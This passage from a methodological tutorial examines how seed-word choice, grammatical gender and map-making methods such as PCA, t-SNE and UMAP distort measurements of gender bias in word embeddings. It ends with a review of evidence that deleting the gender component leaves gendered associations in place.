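With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when r is only 0.09. An average over many pairs can therefore be fairly steady even if any two of them agree poorly, so an alpha of 0.7 doesn't justify using just one pair. A plot can show this disagreement with a bar for each word, running from its lowest to its highest score across the pairs. If the bar crosses zero, which way the word leans depends on which pair is used.

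### Seed lists that build in the result

Longer seed lists may contain the stereotype that the analyst wants to measure. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 widely cited papers, seven of which had reused sets from earlier work. One set for *female* includes *baker*, *counselor*, *nanny* and *socialite*. On an axis built from that set, *nanny* would lie toward the female end partly because it helped define that end.

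The choice of words used to represent women can change the result. Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether reviews of romance novels or of history books portray women more negatively. They took six published sets of female words and measured how close each was to the average vector of a list of unpleasant words. All six sets gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results varied widely in the reviews of history and biography. Depending on the set, the scholar could find a large difference between the genres or none. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same kind of variation when they replicated the comparison.

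Seed words can also fail to separate the two genders. Antoniak and Mimno check for this by ranking the whole vocabulary along the axis and comparing the average ranks of the two seed sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sets for career and family scored 0.933. A female set that included *countrywoman*, *sororal* and *witches* scored only 0.375 when paired with its male counterpart, so the axis barely separated the words used to build it.

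In Antoniak and Mimno's tests on randomly generated seed sets from Wikipedia, the first principal component explained less of the variance when the two sets were more similar (a correlation of −0.67). The replication found this trend in Wikipedia and *New York Times* text but not in two collections of book reviews. More similar sets scored lower on the ranking check in all four collections, so that check seems more dependable than the variance explained. It also takes only a few lines of code.

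### How to get a wanted result from WEAT

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that someone who chooses the seed words freely can make WEAT support almost any claim. They compared pairs of neutral words, using one male and one female seed word each time:

| Words compared | Seed words | Difference in association | Effect size | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *door*, *curtain* | *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.021 | 2.0 | *door* is more male |
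| *door*, *curtain* | *man*, *woman* | 0.071 | 2.0 | *door* is more female |
| *dog*, *cat* | *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.063 | 2.0 | *dog* is more male |
| *dog*, *cat* | *manly*, *womanly* | 0.001 | 2.0 | *dog* is more female |
| *bowtie*, *corsage* | *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.017 | 2.0 | *bowtie* is more male |
| *bowtie*, *corsage* | *masculine*, *girly* | 0.054 | 2.0 | *bowtie* is more female |

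The effect size has its maximum magnitude in every row, even where the difference is 0.001. With one word on each side, the standard deviation is half the gap between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2.

The p-values are just as uninformative. Two words can be split into two groups in only two ways, so the share of splits that give a larger difference is either zero or one half. All six rows have a p-value of zero, which looks highly significant.

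Caliskan and colleagues used eight words in each set for their gender tests, which makes this kind of manipulation much harder. But the table is a good reason to distrust effect sizes from very short lists and to ask for the raw difference in cosines as well.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that WEAT works properly only if the two seed words are equally frequent. In word2vec and GloVe, the length of a word's vector depends on its frequency. Suppose a neutral word has the same dot product with *he* and *she*. The cosine divides each dot product by the length of the seed word's vector, so if *he* and *she* have different lengths, the cosines differ and the word appears to lean toward one gender. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought this rarely matters for gender because pairs such as *man* and *woman* are about equally common in most corpora. In the later Wikipedia counts, *man* is nearly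 twice as frequent as *woman*, and the gap between *he* and *she* is larger.

### Words with a second meaning

A static vector mixes all of a word's meanings, which can affect both the seed words and the plotted words. In "to man a station", *man* means "staff" rather than "male person", but such uses still help determine the word's vector and therefore the direction of any axis built from it.

Capitalising the seed words can also change which way a word leans. Zhang and colleagues compared each seed pair with its capitalised form, which has a separate vector in the Google News embedding. For *she* and *he*, agreement between the two forms on which way the 320 occupations lean was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.65. For *gal* and *guy*, kappa was 0.03, which is close to chance, probably because *Gal* and *Guy* are also first names. Converting all text to lower case before training would merge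 the names with the ordinary words.

With *she* and *he*, the ordinary score gave the right gender for 20 of 26 animal names whose gender is part of their meaning, such as *hen* and *rooster*. Some of the errors may come from words like *lion*, which can mean a male lion or any lion. The Bem traits *tender* and *yielding* probably have a similar problem, since news articles also use them for contract bids and bonds.

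Making a word plural can move it along the *she*–*he* axis. For example, *surgeon* leans male but *surgeons* leans female. The stereotype is presumably the same for both forms, so plotting several forms of each word is a simple way to find unstable positions. To find second meanings, the analyst can list the nearest neighbours of every seed word and plotted word. For *captain*, neighbours such as *midfielder* and *goalkeeper* would confirm the sporting sense.

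### Two runs on the same text

Du and colleagues trained word2vec and GloVe 32 times each on three collections of text, two from Reddit and one from Wikipedia, to see how much the random numbers at the start of training affect gender scores. They measured the agreement between runs with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when every run gives a word the same scores.

For most words the correlation was above 0.6, which Du and colleagues call acceptable, though 0.5 to 0.75 is only moderate by the guideline they cite. Very unstable words were rare. With word2vec on Wikipedia, the correlation fell below 0.5 for 0.01% of the 10,000 most common English words and 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Frequent words were more stable, and singular seed pairs such as *girl* and *boy* tended to be more stable than plural ones. The random start therefore matters much less than the choice of seed pair, except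 for rare words.

The choice of training method, word2vec or GloVe, explained 18% of the variation in stability from word to word, while the choice of text explained only about 1%. The researchers used default settings for both methods, so this doesn't show which is better.

Repeating the training on identical text also doesn't show how much a word's position depends on which documents are in the collection. If a small corpus happens to include a few long articles about one female architect, *architect* will lean toward *she* in every run. Antoniak and Mimno therefore trained 20 embeddings, each on a random sample of documents drawn with replacement, so that some documents appeared several times and others not at all. An analyst who does this can plot the spread of a word's 20 projections as an error bar. This is most useful for small collections, where a handful of documents can supply most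 of a word's occurrences.

### Nouns with grammatical gender

In Spanish, the word for *moon* is feminine (*la luna*) and the word for *sun* is masculine (*el sol*). In German it is the other way round. Articles and adjectives match the noun's gender, so feminine nouns appear beside many of the same words as the word for *woman*, and training moves them closer to it even when they refer to objects.

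McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, compared the effect of grammatical gender with that of a familiar stereotype. They trained ten embeddings per language on film and television subtitles in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, and used WEAT to test whether career words lie closer to male words and family words to female ones. The average effect size was 1.6 in English, 1.0 in Dutch, 0.85 in German and 1.0 in Spanish, but the German and Spanish results were not statistically significant. They then tested whether grammatically masculine nouns lie closer to male words than feminine nouns do. The effect size was 1.9 in both German and Spanish, close to the maximum of 2.

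Grammatical gender also distorted the measured stereotype. When McCurdy and Serbetçi used only masculine nouns, the career–family association disappeared in both German and Spanish. With only feminine nouns, it was much stronger in German and somewhat stronger in Spanish. The subtitles had less than three million words per language, so these details may not hold in larger collections.

A good check is to plot a few dozen ordinary objects, such as spoons and maps, along with the occupations. If the objects divide by grammatical gender, grammar is influencing the axis. McCurdy and Serbetçi reduced this effect by lemmatising the text, replacing every word with its dictionary form so that *la* and *el* become the same word. Lemmatising nearly eliminated the grammatical association, but it also weakened the career–family association in English and German. In the English text, it turned *she* into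 *he*, which removes some of the evidence that a study of stereotypes needs.

Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, likewise found that nouns of the same grammatical gender lie closer together. Debiasing the finished embedding did not remove the effect. Neutralising the gender markers in the surrounding words before training removed it, but this required careful use of language-specific software for analysing word forms.

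### Separating grammar from meaning on two axes

In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) used separate axes for gendered meaning and grammatical gender, without changing the text. They found the meaning axis by applying PCA to pairs such as *mujer* (woman) and *hombre* (man). They found the grammatical axis from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. Most of these nouns have no partner of the other gender, so the researchers used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups. This axis correctly predicted the grammatical gender of 92% of held-out nouns in Spanish and 83% in French.

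The axes for grammatical gender and meaning overlapped, with a cosine of 0.389, because a word like *mujer* ("woman") is feminine in both grammar and meaning. Zhou and colleagues subtracted the grammatical component from the meaning axis to make the two perpendicular. This removed about 15% of the meaning axis's squared length (0.389²), some of which may have been real information about women and men.

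They then plotted a random selection of Spanish words on both axes. Words for objects, such as maps and spoons, spread out along the grammatical axis but stayed near zero on the axis of meaning, as they should. Occupations fell on the male or female side of both axes. Their masculine and feminine forms were about equally far from zero on the grammatical axis, but the feminine forms were further from zero on the axis of meaning.

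Zhou and colleagues treat this asymmetry as bias. For 58 Spanish occupations, they compared how strongly the masculine and feminine forms are associated with words of their own gender, and found a statistically significant difference. But Spanish speakers also use the masculine form for mixed groups and for people whose sex they don't know, which would bring *doctor* closer to the middle than *doctora* even without stereotypes. To tell the two explanations apart, one could check whether the asymmetry is larger in jobs that people consider unusual for women. If the general use of the masculine form is the cause, the asymmetry should be similar in every job.

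More recently, Xiao and Li (2026) applied the idea to contextual embeddings in Spanish and French in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*. They used nearly 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each language, and compared ordinary Wikipedia sentences with ten neutral templates that mention the noun. The templates gave the purest grammatical axis, because real sentences about the moon may also carry its cultural associations with femininity. The simplest method, subtracting the average vector of one gender's nouns from that of the other, worked better than linear discriminant analysis.

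## What is lost when hundreds of dimensions are flattened to two?

An axis plot shows only the one or two directions the analyst chose, so readers know what is missing. A map is meant to represent all the directions at once. Ideally, the distance between any two words on the map would match their distance in the embedding, but this can be impossible with as few as four words.

Suppose four words are all 1 unit apart. Three of them fit on the page as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but the fourth would have to sit above the page. In the middle of the triangle, it would be only 0.58 units from each corner. A square distorts the distances less, but its diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides, and no flat arrangement of four points has a smaller ratio between the longest and shortest distances.

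In general, n equidistant points need n − 1 dimensions, so a 300-dimensional embedding has room for 301 of them. On a page, the stretching gets worse as the number of words grows. If the shortest distance on the map is d, discs of diameter d centred on the words don't overlap. If the longest distance is D, all the discs lie within a region at most D + d across, and no region of that width has a larger area than a disc. Comparing the areas gives

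$$n\,d^2 \le (D + d)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D}{d} \ge \sqrt{n} - 1$$

If the 327 occupations in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study were all equally far apart, any two-dimensional map would show some pair at least 17 times as far apart as another. Real occupations are not equidistant, but unrelated words nearly are. For evenly spread unit vectors in 300 dimensions, about 95% of the distances between pairs fall between 1.33 and 1.49.

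In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) criticise flat maps of biological cells, in which each cell starts as a list of numbers recording the activity of its genes. They overstate a theorem when they write that keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. The theorem's formula, 8 ln(10,000)/0.2², shows that 1,842 dimensions are enough for any 10,000 points, but a particular set may need far fewer. For example, 10,000 word vectors with 300 numbers each fit into 300 dimensions without any error.

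### What a PCA map keeps

To make a PCA map, the program subtracts the mean of the plotted vectors, then finds the direction along which the words vary most and the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it. Each word's projections onto these two directions, or components, are its coordinates on the map. Subtracting the mean does no harm here, but it does when building a gender axis from difference vectors.

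Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, and the map keeps the sum of the first two shares. The four equidistant words vary equally in all three directions, so two components keep two thirds of the variance, and the choice of which two to show is arbitrary.

PCA projects word vectors onto a plane, which can shorten the distance between two words but can't lengthen it. Words that are far apart on a PCA map are therefore far apart in the embedding, but words that overlap may differ greatly along the third or later components, which the map omits.

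Two components usually keep little of the variance in language data. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia, using 768-dimensional vectors from a language model. The first two components kept 6.6% of the variance, compared with about 49% in each of two collections of cells.

*Single Training Dimension Selection for Word Embedding with PCA* (2019) reports that in a 1,000-dimensional word embedding, the first component explained 69.2 times as much variance as the last. Every other component explains at least as much as the last, so the first two together can hold at most about 12% of the variance. The share also depends on the training method. According to *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019), the top 100 components hold more of the variance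 in fastText vectors than in GloVe or word2vec vectors.

The largest differences between words may also be uninteresting. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) applied PCA to GloVe vectors for the vocabulary of *War and Peace*. The first component ran from rare words such as *gerasim*, *maidservant* and *piteously* to common ones such as *any*, *than* and *government*. The paper treats this contrast as an artefact of GloVe.

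Gender usually accounts for too little of the variance to determine the layout. If the occupations' projections on the gender axis are normally distributed around zero, their DirectBias of 0.08 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The total variance of unit vectors is at most 1, so gender accounts for roughly 1% of it, or slightly more. Differences in frequency or subject matter can easily account for more than that and so determine the two plotted dimensions.

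The result changes if the analyst plots only words such as *queen*, *king*, *she* and *he*. With half the words at 0.4 on the gender axis and half at −0.4, the variance along it is 0.16, and gender may well become the first component. So a PCA map that separates female words from male ones may mainly reflect the choice of words, and a map that doesn't separate them is no evidence that the embedding lacks gendered associations. The analyst can check how strongly each coordinate is related to gender by correlating it with the words' projections on the gender axis.

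### How t-SNE arranges the words

t-SNE largely ignores long distances and concentrates on keeping neighbours together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the formulas and then prove what can go wrong.

The program first turns distances into probabilities. For each word i, it centres a bell curve on the word's vector, x_i, and gives every other word j a share that falls with distance:

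$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-|x_i - x_j|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-|x_i - x_k|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The shares for each word add up to 1. The program sets the width of each word's curve, σ_i, so that every word has the same perplexity, a number the analyst chooses in advance. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with a non-negligible share. If 30 words have a share of 1/30 each and the rest have zero, the perplexity is exactly 30. A word in a crowded part of the embedding gets a narrow curve and an isolated word gets a wide one. This is one reason why the spacing of words on the map is a poor guide to how crowded they are in the embedding.

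A word can be among another's nearest neighbours without the reverse being true, so the program combines the two probabilities into one number for the pair, p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n, where n is the number of words.

It then gives each word a position y_i on the page and calculates a second set of probabilities from these positions, using a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + |y_i - y_j|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} (1 + |y_k - y_l|^2)^{-1}}$$

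This curve has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly. At a distance of 3 its height is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, whereas the bell curve e^(−distance²) falls to about 0.0001. A page has much less room around each word than a 300-dimensional space, so a bell curve would crowd moderately close words together. The heavy tail lets them spread out.

Finally, the program moves the words around the page in small steps to make the two sets of probabilities more alike. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

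$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

If two words are close in the original space but far apart on the page, their p is large and their q is small, which adds a lot to the sum. Unrelated words placed close together add little because their p is nearly zero. t-SNE therefore penalises separating true neighbours more than creating false ones. The sum can also have many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different maps.

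### UMAP and LargeVis

LargeVis, which Schmidt used for the map of teacher reviews, is a faster variant of t-SNE, and UMAP builds on it. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 of them by default. It pulls linked points together and pushes each point away from randomly chosen others. As de Bodt and colleagues explain, attraction is stronger in UMAP than in t-SNE, which makes clusters more compact.

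Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, tested UMAP on data that was already two-dimensional. They scattered 1,000 points evenly over a flat ring and used the ring itself as the starting layout, so UMAP should ideally have left the points where they were. Instead, it squeezed the ring almost to a thin line. They showed mathematically that UMAP's random sampling makes the forces pushing points apart much weaker than its published formula implies. A thin string of words on a UMAP map may therefore be a broad band in the embedding.

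### Why t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Suppose we add the same constant, C, to every squared distance in the data. Each term in the formula for the neighbour probabilities becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2 + C}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma^2}\right) \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The factor containing C appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. It cancels for any σ, so the program also finds the same σ as before for the required perplexity. All the probabilities stay the same, and so do the maps that t-SNE can produce.

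For example, suppose a word has just two others around it, at squared distances of 1 and 4, and 2σ² is 3. The two words' probabilities are in the ratio e^(−1/3) to e^(−4/3), which gives 73% and 27%. If we add 100 to both squared distances, the ratio becomes e^(−101/3) to e^(−104/3), and the probabilities are still 73% and 27%. But the distances themselves have changed from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20, so the second word, which was twice as far away as the first, is now only 1.5% farther.

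A common measure of how well clusters separate is the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A point's silhouette score is b − a divided by the larger of the two, where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. With a = 1 and b = 2, the score is 0.5. With a = 10.05 and b = 10.20, it is about 0.015, so the clusters hardly exist, yet t-SNE would draw them just as clearly. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any clustered dataset there is another with exactly the same t-SNE maps and a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. They built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 cells.

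Adding a constant to every distance doesn't change their order, so each word keeps the same nearest neighbours. But the map can't show how much closer those neighbours are than other words. If occupations form two clusters, the width of the gap between them doesn't measure how different the two groups are.

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also help t-SNE find real groups. Random noise in hundreds of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to each squared distance, which can hide those groups from methods that try to reproduce distances. Analysts often apply PCA before t-SNE, and the constant then no longer cancels exactly, but in the researchers' tests, data with very different degrees of clustering still produced similar plots.

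Nearly identical data can also give very different maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by no more than about 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different t-SNE maps. They also proved that any map t-SNE can produce from any data can come from points this close to equidistant. The researchers chose the changes deliberately, so random errors in an embedding may not have such large effects. But unrelated words are nearly equidistant, so small differences determine how t-SNE arranges them, and the position of one unrelated group relative to another doesn't mean much.

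### One extra point, and outliers that disappear

In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two overlapping clouds in 2,000 dimensions. A t-SNE map of the points showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the map. A PCA map of the same data hardly changed.

The mean has this effect because in high dimensions it is closer to most points than they are to one another. In any dataset, the average squared distance between two points is about twice the average squared distance from a point to the mean. With thousands of dimensions, individual distances hardly differ from these averages, so the mean, once added, becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. It then takes up much of the probability that would otherwise hold each cluster together.

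Someone mapping words could create such a point by accident, for example by adding the average of all the occupation vectors as a labelled reference point. Computing the map without the average would be safer. In the researchers' tests, UMAP was less sensitive to a single extra point, but several extra points could still change the shapes of its clusters.

t-SNE maps understate how far outliers are from the rest of the data. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme a point is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the width of the region those points cover. They proved that on a t-SNE map with many points this number cannot exceed about 3.3, however remote the point is in the original data, and in practice it rarely exceeded 0.2. Each word's neighbour probabilities must add up to 1, even if all its neighbours are far away, so t-SNE draws the word close to other words.

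In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of which were fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them together. Similarly, a map of adjectives can place a word with no close neighbours in the original embedding inside a cluster, where it looks like a typical member.

### Would a better algorithm help?

t-SNE and UMAP give up accurate distances in order to keep neighbours together, but even keeping neighbours together can be impossible on a page. Suppose a map has to place neighbours less than some distance r apart and all other pairs at least r apart. Now take a word with six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. *Pitch* could be such a word, since it can mean a throw, a musical note, tar, a sales talk, a sports field or the slope of a roof. All six neighbours must lie within r of *pitch* but at least r from one another.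 Seen from *pitch*, any two of them must then be more than 60 degrees apart, and only five directions with such gaps fit into a full circle.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied this problem for any possible pattern of neighbours. They also considered a looser requirement that allows some pairs of non-neighbours to lie closer together than some pairs of neighbours. For almost all patterns, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so no fixed number is enough for datasets of every size. When each point has only a few neighbours, the number grows slightly more slowly but still without limit. The problem remains even when the data has clear clusters.

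This rules out an algorithm that keeps every point's neighbours in every large dataset, but it is less informative about a map of ordinary size. For 10,000 words with ten neighbours each, the researchers' formula for the strict requirement gives a minimum of only about 1.5 dimensions, and a page has two. "Almost all patterns" also refers to patterns picked at random, and the neighbours of words are far from random. The analyst has to measure how many neighbours a particular map has lost.

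### Measuring how faithful a map is

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of *nurse* in an embedding are *midwife*, *nurses*, *hospital*, *doctor* and *physician*, while on the map they are *midwife*, *nurses*, *hospital*, *surgeon* and *patient*. These invented lists are enough to work out three common measures:

- The share of neighbours kept is 3 out of 5, or 60%.
- The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either list. Here it is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57.
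- The share of map neighbours in the same category is 100% if the category is medicine, because *surgeon* and *patient* are also medical words.

The analyst averages these figures over all the words. A random map of 10,000 words would keep about 0.1% of each word's ten nearest neighbours, so keeping 20% would be far better than chance. A fourth measure is the correlation between distances in the embedding and distances on the page.

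No method does best on every measure. On the four datasets that de Bodt and colleagues mapped, t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to reproduce all distances, gave the best correlation between original and mapped distances. An average score can also hide parts of a map that are much worse than others. For this reason, *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) lets the user select a group of points and see how well the map preserves that group's neighbours.

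### The dispute over maps of cells

The sharpest argument about such maps is between biologists and statisticians who study single cells. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after flattening, using Jaccard distance, which is 0 when the two sets of neighbours are identical and 1 when they share none. For t-SNE and UMAP maps, the average distance was consistently above 0.7. They also looked for small groups in which every cell was equally far from the others. Some of these groups were tightly packed in the original data and others were widely spread, but both kinds looked equally scattered on the UMAP map.

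To show how arbitrary t-SNE and UMAP maps are, Chari and Pachter wrote a program called Picasso that arranges cells in any chosen shape, such as an elephant. They scored each map on how well it preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploring data, and recommended answering specific questions with measurements in the original space.

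Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They added measures based on neighbours, using the same three datasets:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours kept | more than 15%, less than 40% | less than 5% |
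| Accuracy of cell types among map neighbours | more than 90% | less than 62% |

The elephant is therefore a much worse map than t-SNE or UMAP, and comparing them with it doesn't show that they are arbitrary. The defence might be biased towards maps that emphasise clusters, because the original researchers had found the cell types by clustering. Lause and colleagues checked this with simulated cells whose true types they knew, and reached the same conclusions.

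The two sides agree more about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Chari and Pachter's Jaccard distance of "above 0.7" means that a map keeps less than about 46% of a point's 30 neighbours, which is compatible with the 15% to 40% in the defence. Both sides accept that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use the coordinates for further calculations. They disagree about whether a map that replaces most exact neighbours with similar ones is good enough for forming hypotheses.

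Lause and colleagues also found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the original data. They suggest that distances in high dimensions are unreliable and not worth preserving. But Bergam and colleagues later proved that t-SNE can draw well-separated clusters whether the original separation is large or tiny, so a high silhouette score on the map is poor evidence that the types are very distinct.

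The 2025 review by de Bodt and colleagues defends the maps as tools for exploration but advises against using them to support definitive scientific statements. The review is not neutral, since its 21 authors include Kobak, who co-wrote the defence, and Leland McInnes, a co-creator of UMAP. In 2026, *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* still described the methods as controversial and offered software that shows where a map is stretched.

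The review's map of Wikipedia paragraphs is the closest of these tests to a map of words. t-SNE and UMAP both grouped the paragraphs into recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics, while PCA didn't separate them clearly. This suggests that t-SNE can help find words with related meanings. It is weaker evidence that t-SNE can show gendered associations, because occupations and adjectives lean toward *she* or *he* by degrees and don't divide into distinct types as many cells do.

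### Maps that change, and maps that stay the same

Rerunning t-SNE or UMAP with a different random start is an obvious way to check a map. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. Some maps hardly changed between runs, while in others even the number of visible clusters differed. An analyst who looks at only one run can't tell whether the map is stable.

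A pattern that appears in nearly every UMAP map of the same data can still be false. When the researchers repeatedly ran UMAP on a single cloud of normally distributed points in three dimensions, nearly every run showed the same dense and sparse patches. The distribution had no such patches, and UMAP was reproducing accidents of the sample. Adding about 1% to 5% random noise to the data before each run weakened these false patterns without much effect on the maps' overall quality. The researchers then aligned the maps and plotted each point at its median position.

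The word vectors are uncertain too, and rerunning the map on the same vectors can't show this. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) estimated this uncertainty for GloVe and drew it as an ellipse around each word on a two-dimensional plot. The ellipses were smaller for frequent words such as *she* and *large* than for rarer ones such as *rigs* and *illumination*. A rare adjective may therefore appear at the edge of a cluster because of a handful of sentences.

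### How scientists read the maps

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers use these plots. They counted 21,249 papers outside computing, mathematics and engineering that cite a flattening method. Linguistics ranked fifth among the subjects by the share of its papers citing one. They then closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business.

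The most common task, in 65% of the 71 papers, was comparing several clusters. In 48%, the writers interpreted whole regions or directions of the plot. Both are risky with t-SNE and UMAP, because these methods do not reliably preserve the distances between clusters and their axes have no inherent meaning. Cashman and colleagues still found papers that interpreted the gaps between clusters in such plots, and one that used the four quarters of a plot to define four groups. Others used PCA to look for clusters, though earlier tests had found it unsuitable for that.

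In many papers, researchers also used a plot as an informal test. They already knew the groups, coloured the points by group and took visible separation as confirmation that the data could be used to distinguish the groups. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the dimensions instead, since flattening loses information. Likewise, if the colours mix on a map of occupations coloured by gender, a classifier might still separate the groups easily in 300 dimensions.

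Some misreadings are easy to discourage. De Bodt and colleagues recommend removing the tick marks and axis labels from t-SNE and UMAP plots, using the same scale in both directions, and reporting the share of neighbours that the map preserves. For PCA, they recommend labelling each axis with its share of the variance. They also advise checking any pattern in a plot against the original data. If *receptionist* appears next to *nurse* on a map of occupations, the analyst can calculate the cosine similarity between their original vectors and count how many other occupations are closer to *nurse*.

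## Can a map show bias that the gender axis misses?

The best-known way of debiasing an embedding deletes each word's component along the gender axis, so an axis plot looks neutral even if gendered associations remain in other directions. A map could still show them. In 2019, two researchers used maps to illustrate their argument that debiasing had mostly hidden gendered associations instead of removing them.

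### Deleting the gender component

Bolukbasi and colleagues start by neutralising every word that isn't gender-specific by definition. For each word w, the program subtracts the component along the gender axis g and rescales what is left to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{|w - (w \cdot g)\,g|}$$

The invented unit vector for *nurse*, (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), has a projection of 0.24 on the gender axis, (0.71, 0, −0.71). Subtracting 0.24 times the axis leaves (0.5, 0.67, 0.5), which has a projection of zero. This changes the cosine of *nurse* with *she* from 0.95 to 0.88, and with *he* from 0.76 to 0.88.

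The program then equalises pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. These two vectors also differ in directions other than g, and in the Google News embedding *babysit* is much closer to *grandmother*. Equalising gives both words the same average vector outside the gender axis and places them at equal distances on either side of zero. If e₁ and e₂ are the equalised pair, their difference now lies entirely along g. A neutralised word has no component along g, so

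$$w' \cdot (e_1 - e_2) = 0$$

*Babysit* is therefore equally close to *grandmother* and *grandfather*. But equalising also erases harmless differences between the words, such as the use of *grandfather* as a verb.

The equation puts every neutralised word at exactly zero on an axis plot of the debiased embedding, so DirectBias is also zero. Trying a different seed pair, normally a good check, makes no difference if the program has equalised that pair too. The method also did well on a test with a less predetermined result. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 *she*–*he* analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing, and 6% afterwards.

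Deleting the gender component, however, barely changes how close neutral words are to one another. If two words have a cosine of 0.5 and each has a projection of 0.08 on the gender axis, the average for occupations, the deletion lowers their cosine only to 0.497. So *nurse* no longer leans toward *she* but keeps most of its old neighbours, many of which used to lean the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this indirect bias, which they illustrated with *softball* and *receptionist*, but did not measure how common it was.

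### Gonen and Goldberg's experiments

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) measured the bias left in two debiased embeddings. One was the Google News embedding after neutralising and equalising. The other was GN-GloVe, a 2018 variant of GloVe trained to put gender information in the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number.

They set aside words that are gendered by definition, then used each embedding before debiasing to find the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words. They split these into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres among the words, assigns each word to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The algorithm is given no gender labels, so if the remaining directions were unrelated to gender, its clusters would match the words'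 original lean about half the time.

| Measure | Google News, before | Google News, after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster matching their original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Unseen words that a classifier labelled correctly | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between lean and neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
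| Correlation between lean and neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The classifier was a support vector machine that can draw a curved boundary. Gonen and Goldberg trained it on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. For the correlations, they counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male and compared this with the word's original projection. After debiasing, *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

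They also repeated three WEAT tests, using first names to represent women and men because debiasing deals directly with words such as *girl* and *brother*. In both embeddings, women's and men's names still differed significantly in their associations with career versus family, maths versus arts, and science versus arts.

The paper's t-SNE maps show the same 1,000 words before and after debiasing, coloured by their original lean. The maps illustrate the finding but add no evidence for it. All the figures in the table come from the full vectors, so the finding doesn't depend on t-SNE, which can draw clear clusters where there are hardly any. The maps still depend on the gender axis, because the colours come from projections in the undebiased embedding. Without those colours, a reader couldn't tell that the two groups had anything to do with gender.

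Other researchers have found the same pattern, though the size of the effect varies. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) tested four Dutch embeddings. In three of them, k-means separated the words almost perfectly before and after debiasing. In the fourth, k-means matched only 61% of the words before debiasing and 60% after.

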